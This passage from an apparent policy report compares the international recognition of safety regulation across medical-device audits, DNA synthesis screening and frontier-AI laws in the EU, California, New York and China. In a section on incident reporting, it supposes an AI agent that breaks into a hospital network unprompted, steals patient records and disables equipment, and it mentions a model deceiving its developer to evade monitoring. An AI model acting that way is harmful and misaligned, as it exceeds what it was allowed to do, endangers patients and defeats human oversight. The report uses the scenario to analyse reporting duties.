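Regulators have gone further in sharing audits. The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets a manufacturer satisfy the routine requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States with one audit. A private auditing company examines how the manufacturer designs its products, controls its suppliers and handles complaints. The regulators assess the auditing companies. An auditor who finds a threat to public health must tell the regulators within five working days.

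Each country uses the audit report differently. Canada requires one for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts it in place of a routine inspection but can still send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem. A good audit doesn't get a device approved anywhere, because it shows that the company works carefully, not that the product helps patients.

A shared audit also carries the risk that the 737 MAX exposed, since one auditor's mistake affects all five countries. The manufacturer pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone, showed how serious this can be. The company could sell its implants throughout the EU because one private German body had approved its quality system. Hundreds of thousands of women received them before French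 inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

American inspectors had found serious manufacturing problems at the same company's plant ten years earlier, while looking at a different type of implant. This warning sign from an independent regulator did not lead European authorities to the fraud. The EU has since required unannounced audits, which are harder for a dishonest manufacturer to prepare for.

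AI creates a further difficulty because developers often want to retrain a model after approval. Requiring a new application for every update might leave hospitals with an inferior version for months, but if updates needed no approval, the software could gradually become something the regulator had never examined.

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve certain changes in advance. The developer submits a plan in which it describes the changes, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new brands of scanner if each new version detects at least 95 percent of cases in a test set never used for training. If a version passed, the company could release it without applying again. It would need a new application to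 use the software on children if the FDA had approved it only for adults.

Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published common principles for such plans in 2023, including that the permitted changes should have clear limits. But American approval of a plan would not allow the same update in Britain, so a company could end up maintaining a different version for each country.

| Arrangement | What regulators share | What each decides for itself |
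|---|---|---|
| Validation of aircraft | Tests and findings of compliance | Its standards, its own certificate and any grounding |
| Single audit of device makers | A report on how the company works | Whether to approve the device or inspect again |
| Machine-learning principles | What good evidence looks like | How much evidence is enough |
| Plans for changing AI devices | What a sound plan contains | Which changes to allow |

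This is a more precise kind of equivalence than the one in the Cambridge study of regional forums. Regulators treat a particular test or audit as equivalent because they know how the other side produced it, so they do not have to assume that two whole systems of rules achieve the same result.

### Conditions for trust

Recognition requires a common minimum standard, because no regulator wants to accept approvals from a country with much weaker rules, but standards can differ if they are close enough. The aviation agreement between the EU and Japan (European Union, 2020) makes acceptance depend on confidence that both systems ensure a "sufficiently equivalent level of safety". It also requires each side to remain confident in the other's procedures, so one favourable assessment at the start is not enough.

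Regulators also need shared data to know whether that confidence is still justified. The FAA and EASA send each other reports of failures and defects in the products they have certified. Companies might resist this if their trade secrets could leak, so the EU-US treaty restricts who may see confidential material. The 737 MAX shows how much the second regulator depends on the quality of what companies tell the first, since the FAA could not explain to EASA what it had not understood itself.

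Inspection rights let each authority check the other's claims. Under the treaty that the FAA publishes, each authority helps the other get access to companies in its territory and may take part in the other's internal quality checks. EASA used this kind of access after the crashes, when it audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer.

The power to withdraw protects a country when the other three conditions fail. Either side may act immediately against a danger, as EASA did in March 2019, but must inform the other within 15 days. If the two sides cannot settle a disagreement about approvals, either can suspend acceptance with 30 days' notice. California's SB 53 has a similar safeguard for the federal standards it accepts.

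Withdrawal can also happen for political reasons. The EU and Switzerland had long recognised each other's assessments of medical devices, but in May 2021 the EU let that arrangement lapse during a broader dispute about their relationship. Swiss companies then needed a representative in the EU to sell the same devices there, even though the devices had not become less safe.

Countries that want to recognise each other's AI audits would need to create most of these conditions from scratch. The United Nations University proposal for "governance passports" would provide shared certificates, but a certificate is of little use if the country accepting it can't see incident reports, inspect the developer or later stop accepting it.

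### When the device contains a general-purpose model

Sector regulators have strengths in dealing with AI. A medical-device regulator can ask how many strokes a program misses, compare that with how many doctors miss, and require tests on patients like those it will be used on. The regulator also already has legal powers and a system for reporting injuries. An agency that supervised all AI would have to acquire this kind of knowledge separately for medicine, banking and aviation.

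These strengths depend on the product having a definite purpose. Suppose a company builds a program that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. It rents a general-purpose model from a large developer over the internet and adds instructions and a medical database. The company applies for approval as the manufacturer, but the developer owns the model, which is the most important component.

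The regulator has minimum standards for the medical use but not for the underlying model. It can require the program to recognise signs of a heart attack. But no international standard comparable to ICAO's sets how safe a general-purpose model must be before anyone builds a medical device with it, and the forum's machine-learning principles are written for cases where the developer knows the intended use. If the large developer also offers the model as a general assistant and makes no medical claims for it, medical-device law may not apply to that version, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

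The company also may not know what data the model learned from, so it cannot be sure that the data did not include its test cases. A high score might then mean that the model has already seen the answers. Reports about failures are also divided among sectors. If a bank discovers that the same model invents facts when a document is very long, its report may go to a financial regulator while the hospital continues to give the model long patient records.

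Medical device regulators most need to inspect the frontier developers whose models go into devices, but their inspection rights are weakest there. American device rules place the main responsibility on the maker of the finished device, which must control its suppliers, and generally do not apply to companies that make only components. This works if the manufacturer can inspect a supplier's factory or switch suppliers, but a small medical company has little chance of getting a frontier developer to reveal its training methods or internal safety tests.

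The regulator can withdraw the medical product but usually not the model, which would remain available in other products. It also has limited control over changes to the model. A plan approved in advance works only if the company knows when the model changes, but the large developer may update the model or retire the old version for reasons unrelated to medicine. The company can ask for a fixed version in its contract, and a regulator could refuse approval without one.

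Grounding would be even harder to imitate if developers had published the model for anyone to download. Authorities could stop the 737 MAX because they knew where all 387 aircraft were and controlled the airspace, but nobody can recall every copy of a downloaded model. A medical regulator would also have no reason to test whether the model in the emergency program could help someone make a biological weapon, because that is unrelated to the program's medical purpose.

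AI regulators could divide their work as aviation regulators do. An engine gets its own certificate, and the authority that approves the aircraft relies on it while checking how the engine and aircraft work together. A specialised AI authority could examine and certify a general-purpose model, then give medical and financial regulators its findings, along with warnings about failures and changes. Those regulators would still decide whether the model was good enough for a particular use. They would also need the right to question the model's certificate, since an error in it could affect every sector at once.

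## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. The supplier assembles the strand from nucleotides, the chemical building blocks of DNA, so nobody has to extract the gene from a living thing. Drug companies, universities and contract laboratories buy most synthetic DNA, which they use to develop products such as vaccines and diagnostic tests. A malicious customer could use it to make a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample.

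DNA synthesis is a hard case for defenders of many separate arrangements, because customers can go to another supplier if one refuses them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, writing as the head of a DNA synthesis company, warns that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work.

### How suppliers screen an order

Suppliers screen both the ordered sequence and the customer. Software first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A worrying match, which specialists call a "sequence of concern", doesn't prove bad intent, since a vaccine developer may need a gene from the virus it wants to stop. The supplier therefore also finds out who placed the order, whether their institution does this kind of work, and what they plan to do with the DNA. It can then fill, delay or refuse the order.

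*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate that checking a customer's legitimacy costs £0.95 per gene-length order, and describes cost as a major barrier to wider screening. Besides saving this small amount, a supplier that skips screening can deliver faster and never has to turn away a paying customer.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a global map on which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it. However, in interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used.

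### Who has to screen

DNA suppliers wrote the first common rules for screening orders. In 2006, a British newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not properly vetted the order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the screening protocols of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, as a response to incidents like this. The consortium published its protocol in 2009 and revised it in 2017 and 2024. Also in 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first globally negotiated screening standard, which governments are not required to adopt.

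American policy has changed course more than once. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) begins with voluntary guidance issued in 2010 and revised in 2023. The Biden administration went further in 2024 with a new framework. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy only from suppliers that followed it, according to the health department's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR). In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

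| Rules | Legal force | Who must screen | Benchtop machines that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium's protocol | Voluntary | Its members | Any whose maker has not joined |
| ISO 20688-2 | Voluntary unless a government or buyer requires it | Suppliers that adopt it | Any whose maker does not adopt it |
| US policy of November 2026 | Binding as a condition of federal funding, in stages until October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Those already in use, and those that private buyers purchase |
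| UK guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary | Suppliers and machine makers that follow it | Any whose maker ignores it |
| Proposed EU Biotech Act | None yet | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | All for now; the law would require screening functions |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody, though some large suppliers have joined the consortium | All |

The new American policy is stronger than the framework it replaced, which relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, a certified supplier must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers,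 report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test both the software and the suppliers. A researcher who buys from an uncertified supplier can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The 2024 framework already called for manufacturers to build screening into these machines, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains. Under the new policy, a machine may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

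This does nothing about the machines that laboratories already own. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that people could misuse them. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require it. Meanwhile, the machines are spreading. One manufacturer has announced sales agreements for Latin America, South Korea and Japan, in The Scientist's *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements*.

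Private buyers are a larger gap. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A certified supplier may screen its private customers too, but it doesn't have to, and a supplier with only private customers doesn't need certification. NIST's part of the work also depends on funding it may not get.

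The EU's proposal would apply regardless of who paid for the research. Mehta and Hopkins report that member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their annual global revenue. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that an advisory group would watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. The European Commission wants the safeguards to prevent misuse and let companies compete on equal terms. But full negotiations on the law had not begun by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption only in 2027. New Zealand's government also proposed compulsory screening, in a bill that has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. Disputes over other parts of a broad biotechnology law can evidently delay its screening rules.

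These rules differ more in who they cover than in what they tell suppliers to do. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares the customer checks in the ISO standard, the British guidance, the consortium's protocol and the 2024 American framework, and finds that they agree in five areas. For example, all four tell suppliers to verify every customer's identity and to check more closely anyone who orders a sequence of concern.

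There is less agreement about which sequences are dangerous. Zakaria and colleagues point out that suppliers and regulators use different lists and minimum lengths, so two careful suppliers can treat the same order differently.

### What two studies found

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues tested 38 suppliers by placing orders connected to the 1918 influenza virus in the name of a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the consortium. The results became public in 2024.

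Almost every supplier failed the test, so the serious gap it exposed was not quite the weakest-link problem that critics of fragmentation describe. Of the 25 suppliers outside the consortium, 24 shipped, and the consortium's members did barely better. If every country had made the consortium's protocol of the time compulsory, the result would probably have been much the same, because the protocol itself had a blind spot, as the shared standard did in the case of the 737 MAX. The researchers recommended regulating more kinds of genetic material, which suggests that many of the suppliers had not broken any rule.

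A 2025 study in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found a different fault in screening software, which could fail to recognise harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Zakaria and colleagues report that major suppliers updated their screening in response. No law required them to do so, and no central body directed the work. In the same period, the White House took 18 months to replace a policy it had meant to replace in three.

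The repair was probably easier because the field is small and its members already compare their work. Several of the people behind the 2025 study also took part in a comparison of screening tools that NIST helped to run. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) tested the tools on the same set of sequences. When the tools gave different results for a sequence, usually only one differed from the rest, and the researchers could trace the cause to its definition of danger or its method. That gives the tool's makers a good idea of what to examine.

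A later test found that the updated tools varied in performance and still had trouble with some kinds of order. The update also made no difference at suppliers that don't screen orders. A loose network can fix a fault among its members faster than a government can, but it cannot make outsiders join.

### A law for every supplier

Many people in the industry want compulsory screening. Gammack calls the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system", and expects some supplier to eventually put revenue first. In June 2026, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also supported it, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

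A January 2026 Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, including when they sell abroad. Such a law would stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones in the American market. It would also last longer than an executive policy, which the next president can revise.

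Gammack opposes leaving screening to individual American states, because customers could easily get around a patchwork of state laws. They could get around national laws in the same way unless every country with a supplier had such a law and enforced it.

That is a long way off, but government opposition is not the main reason. Zakaria and colleagues find that in many regions screening is absent from political debate. They fear that suppliers there will give up if the first rules demand the most advanced methods. They propose starting with a basic sequence check, simple customer verification, good records and a clear procedure for suspicious orders, and raising expectations later.

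This is a sensible way to set a common minimum standard, but the standard would be low at first. The consortium's members already did more than these basics, yet 12 of 13 failed the influenza test. A basic check would stop an obvious order from a careless or unskilled customer, but governments would have to raise the standard quickly to stop a determined one.

### Buyers who insist on screening

Rules in a large market can influence foreign suppliers even if their own governments have not acted. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. If American buyers could use only suppliers that screen orders, a company in Shenzhen or Berlin would have to screen to keep those customers. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal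 gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* makes the same case and predicts that the rules would reach Chinese suppliers.

The estimate assumes that a supplier which screens orders from American customers screens all its orders. But a company could screen the orders it ships to Boston and not those it ships to Jakarta. The United States could prevent this by certifying only suppliers that screen every order worldwide. The present policy doesn't cover even all domestic orders, since it leaves out private American customers.

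A malicious customer needs only one willing supplier, so purchasing rules that covered half of all orders would reduce the danger by less than half. Companies that sell only in their own region would have no reason to change. Purchasing rules therefore work best on large international suppliers, many of which already screen.

Still, partial coverage can deter people if they don't know where the gaps are. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. With 700 suppliers, the first target could leave almost 140 that don't screen. Monrad and colleagues also want bad actors to struggle to find out which ones.

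In Hirshleifer's example of the sea wall, water flows over the lowest stretch without having to search for it, but a buyer of dangerous DNA has to look for a careless supplier and may attract police attention while doing so. If four in five suppliers would catch and report a dangerous order, a buyer who picked one at random would have an 80 percent chance of being reported at the first attempt. A buyer who already knew which suppliers were careless would face almost no risk.

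The American policy may work against this kind of secrecy. Researchers need to know which suppliers the government has certified, but malicious buyers could use a public list to avoid those suppliers. The problem would shrink as more suppliers earned certification.

Purchasing rules are more promising for benchtop machines. Manufacturers can build in screening before sale, so the United States and the EU could extend it to buyers elsewhere by requiring it in every machine a company sells, including exports. The rules would not cover machines from companies that avoid both markets or older machines already in laboratories.

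### Shared tools and the countries that matter most

Free or cheap software gives DNA suppliers one less excuse for not screening orders. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers a screening tool called the Common Mechanism, which experts from four continents helped to design. The organisation's base in Geneva is meant to reassure suppliers that it doesn't serve any one government. One update to a shared tool can also improve screening at every company that uses it.

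This remedy needs no treaty or large market, but it depends on suppliers wanting to screen. Zakaria and colleagues add that a willing supplier in a country without a policy may have nowhere to report a suspicious order. If the supplier refuses the order and tells nobody, the customer can try again elsewhere. Even a country that isn't ready to pass a law could help by naming an office to receive such reports.

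Of the three remedies, only universal law requires every country to take part. Purchasing rules require the large markets to adopt them, and shared tools require a few capable developers and many willing users. The large markets could therefore achieve most of the early progress. However, they cannot influence a supplier that has no customers there and does not want to screen its orders. Only that supplier's own government can compel it to do so.

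China's decision matters more than most because about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are Chinese, according to ChinaTalk. BGI and Tsingke, two of the largest, already belong to the consortium and say they screen orders, so a Chinese law could build on what leading companies do now. Mistrust between the United States and China makes it hard to share information about suspicious customers, but each government could require screening at home without sharing any.

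ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the agenda of the two countries' AI talks, partly because compliance is relatively easy to verify. Esvelt's group tested 38 suppliers by placing orders, without inspecting any laboratories. If the two governments agreed to allow such test orders, each could check the other's suppliers this way.

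## European, American and Chinese rules for developers of frontier AI

Only a handful of companies can train a frontier AI model, compared with more than 700 that supply synthetic DNA. Most of these AI developers are American or Chinese, so a few governments could set rules for nearly all of them. The main rules so far are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a series of Chinese regulations on AI services.

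The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office could begin to enforce them in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. China has no general AI law yet.

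### Which developers the rules cover

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

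Both states impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train a model as powerful as any on the market without being subject to them. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but neither act would fine it for failing to do so, because both states fine only large developers. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose dangers that require another law. From January 2027, a California department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

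The EU has no revenue threshold for models with systemic risk, although small companies may get simpler ways to comply.

China's rules depend instead on whether a service is offered to the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content. If a service could influence public opinion, as most chatbots can, the provider must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. These rules cover even a weak model if it is offered to the public, but not a powerful one that a company uses only for its own research. In California and New York, by contrast, large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their own models internally.

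China may soon have a size-based threshold too, but for exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports on a draft that would restrict overseas transfers of core technology for some AI models. It would cover models trained on sensitive data if they have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's top ten.

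### Safety plans, evaluators and fines

| | EU | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | AI service open to the public |
| Safety plan | Full copy to the AI Office | Public, with redactions | Public and "in detail", with redactions | Security assessment for the regulator |
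| Outside evaluation | Expected, with exceptions | Developer explains its approach | Same as California | Officials test many services |
| Highest fine | 3% of world revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 10 million yuan for the gravest cybersecurity violations |

The AI Act states the duties of general-purpose model developers in a few lines. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details, and its safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance by other means.

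Under the code, a developer must sort risks into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The AI Office must receive the unredacted plan within five business days of its confirmation.

In California and New York, anyone can read the plan, but the developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Publication lets outside researchers and employees notice when a company breaks its promises. A developer would probably be more candid in a confidential forecast of its next dangerous model, so a government could reasonably ask for both a public plan and a confidential forecast.

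The EU code is more demanding about risk assessment than the state laws. Before releasing a model, the developer must identify its risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model and harmful manipulation of people. The state laws cover similar risks, except for manipulation, but don't prescribe a method. They require a large developer to publish a summary of its assessments with each new model.

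SB 53, the EU code and the RAISE Act all let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so none sets a common limit.

The EU code also normally calls for independent experts to evaluate the model, with exceptions such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. California and New York only require a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators and how much they were involved in assessing each model, so a company that used none could comply by saying so.

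For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The AI Office can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

Neither state gives its regulator a comparable power, though New York comes closest. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so this is a registration requirement that doesn't involve judging whether the model is safe.

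### A model breaks into a hospital

Suppose a company in San Francisco sells a frontier model in Europe and the United States. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, its engineers discover that an AI agent running on the model has broken into a hospital group's computers and copied patient records. Nobody told the agent to do this, and nobody has been hurt.

If the company signed the EU code, it has until Saturday 6 February to report the breach to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The deadline would be two days if the model had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes updates every four weeks after the first report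 until the company resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California and New York probably don't require the company to report the theft of hospital records. Their definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophic harm and a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the theft is neither. The company would have to report if the model had deceived the company to get around its monitoring and so made a catastrophe much more likely.

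The same definition excludes most thefts of a model. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the company would have to tell the two states only if the theft led to death or injury. In the EU, the theft of weights is a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. The European rule makes more sense because stolen weights can't be recalled, so a warning is most useful before anyone has been hurt.

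Suppose the agent also disables equipment and a patient dies. In New York, the company must report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, so its deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February. California allows 15 days, until 16 February. If other patients are in imminent danger, both states require the company to warn an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

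Whether an incident must be reported also depends on its cause. If a criminal had used the model to attack the hospital, a single death might not be reportable in either state, because the developer would not have lost control of the model and the harm would be far from catastrophic.

| Authority | Deadline if only records are stolen | Deadline if a patient dies | Whom the authority may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
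| EU AI Office | 5 days | 5 days, or 2 for critical infrastructure | EU national authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably none | 15 days | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |
| New York's new AI office | Probably none | 72 hours | Other government bodies, at its discretion |

China has the shortest deadlines. Under rules in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a significant cybersecurity incident to their provincial internet regulator within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one. The duty falls on whoever runs the affected network, so it would clearly apply to a Chinese developer if someone attacked its own servers, but less clearly if its model attacked a hospital's network.

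Each of the three Western authorities may share what it learns, but the provisions on sharing don't require any of them to warn the others. California's list of recipients doesn't mention other states or foreign governments. New York's wording is broad enough to include both. The AI Office can share confidential information abroad only with regulators that have agreed to protect it.

In the case of the stolen records, the AI Office might be the only one of the three to receive a report, even though the developer is in California. A hospital in Manila could remain exposed to the same fault because no law requires anyone to tell the hospital about it. California will publish information about incidents starting in 2027, and New York starting in 2028, but only once a year and without naming companies.

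New York and California may each accept an equivalent federal standard in place of their own, but only New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time it files the report. If California accepted a federal standard, it might not learn about an incident at a company based in the state. New York's approach is the better model for mutual recognition because the company follows only one standard and both regulators still receive its reports.

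### Where one set of documents is enough

A developer could write one safety plan for the EU, California and New York if it followed the strictest rule on each point. It would use the EU's risk tiers, add the detail that New York requires, and publish a version without the sensitive parts. METR (2025) has drafted a model safety framework that links its text to the measures in the EU code.

New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The change may make it easier for developers to comply in several states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The two laws now have almost identical lists of what a safety plan must cover. New York also accepts a system card for the required disclosures, as California does, so a developer can publish one document per new model for both states.

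Incident reports carry over less easily between jurisdictions. A report that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will also be early enough for California, and the company can add to it for the EU. But a single form doesn't help if the company has to file it in only one place. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same event.

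China's rules are largely about what a model may say, so very little of this paperwork would satisfy the Chinese regulator. The national standard for security assessments requires a provider to keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The standard also has a second set of questions, some of them about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. A provider therefore cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

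A draft data policy from November 2026 has the same aim. Companies would have to prevent output that endangers national security or contradicts mainstream values, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). Those that took reasonable precautions could face reduced liability or none.

Other governments control content too. In July 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. But a test of whether a chatbot supports official views cannot be equivalent to a test of whether it would help someone make a virus, because a model could pass either one and fail the other. This is a clearer failure of functional equivalence than any in the Cambridge study, because the laws have different aims.

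Labelling is a more promising area for shared work. China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content took effect in August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. The two sets of rules have overlapping purposes, and companies could use similar technical methods to comply with both, even if they needed a separate visible label for China.

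China's rules may also move closer to Western ones. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* says China is starting with specific regulations and working towards a national law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission said that the government was speeding up legislation covering AI models from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that one goal is to keep increasingly powerful systems under control. Wang also said developers must be open about dangers, incidents and security flaws, and called on countries to share information about flaws.

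If the final law includes these points, a Chinese developer might one day give its government some of the same evidence about loss of control that an American developer gives the AI Office. So far, though, the law is only a statement of intent. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* had reported in May that a comprehensive AI law was one of the year's priorities.

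### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to shape rules around the world without negotiating a treaty. A company may apply European rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to make than two. A foreign government may also copy the European law, sometimes at the request of companies that already comply with it and want their local competitors to do the same.

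Bradford thinks the effect depends on a large market, capable regulators, strict rules and customers who can't easily move elsewhere. It must also be difficult to make different versions of the product for different regions. A car maker, for example, may find it cheaper to design one engine that meets the strictest market's rules than a different engine for each market.

Frontier AI meets this last condition only partly. Training a model can be extremely expensive, so a developer would rarely train a separate one for Europe. American and Indian customers therefore also benefit when a developer tests its model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the AI Office. But a developer can easily switch off a feature for European users or release it later in Europe. The Brussels effect should be strong for safety tests and security, and weak for rules about how people may use the product.

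The best evidence for the first kind of influence is that leading American developers signed the EU code. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents the code as a possible global standard. But a signature doesn't show that the code changed a company's behaviour. California's legislators found that the major developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, and several had done so before the EU code existed. The code drew on those frameworks, so some of the influence ran first from California's companies to Brussels.

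Researchers could measure the effect by comparing the safety tests that signatories ran before and after August 2025, with Meta as an imperfect control. It would be especially informative if a company ran a test that only the EU code required and used the result to change a model for all its customers.

Evidence that other governments copied the EU is mixed. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, and Vietnam's both resemble the EU's AI Act in singling out riskier uses. California's rules for frontier developers draw more on American sources. Their compute threshold of 10^26 operations had appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, while the EU chose a lower one.

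California may be the more influential legislator within the United States. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) predicted that other states might follow SB 53 if there were no federal standard. New York then adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Political scientists call this a "California effect", after the state's car-emission standards, which other states copied. It has produced more visible agreement on frontier AI than the Brussels effect, but it has also spread the narrow definition of an incident, which leaves out stolen model weights.

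### Europe postpones part of its law

The EU has delayed some of the rules it hoped others would copy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones duties for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028, a year later than planned.

The official reason for Europe's delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Some delay was sensible, since a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But the delay weakens Europe's example. Vietnam's law is already in force, so a company may have to meet Vietnam's requirements for a high-risk system before the European ones they resemble.

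The postponement applied to ordinary uses of AI and did not affect the duties of frontier developers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendment gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. This concentrated more power over general-purpose AI in one office. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act. Following the code still does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

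The amendment also makes careful use of functional equivalence. By August 2027 the Commission must identify where existing product-safety laws protect people at least as well as particular requirements of the AI Act. It may then limit those requirements, provided that the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The maker of a medical device, for example, might no longer have to prove the same thing under both sets of rules.

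### Washington and the states

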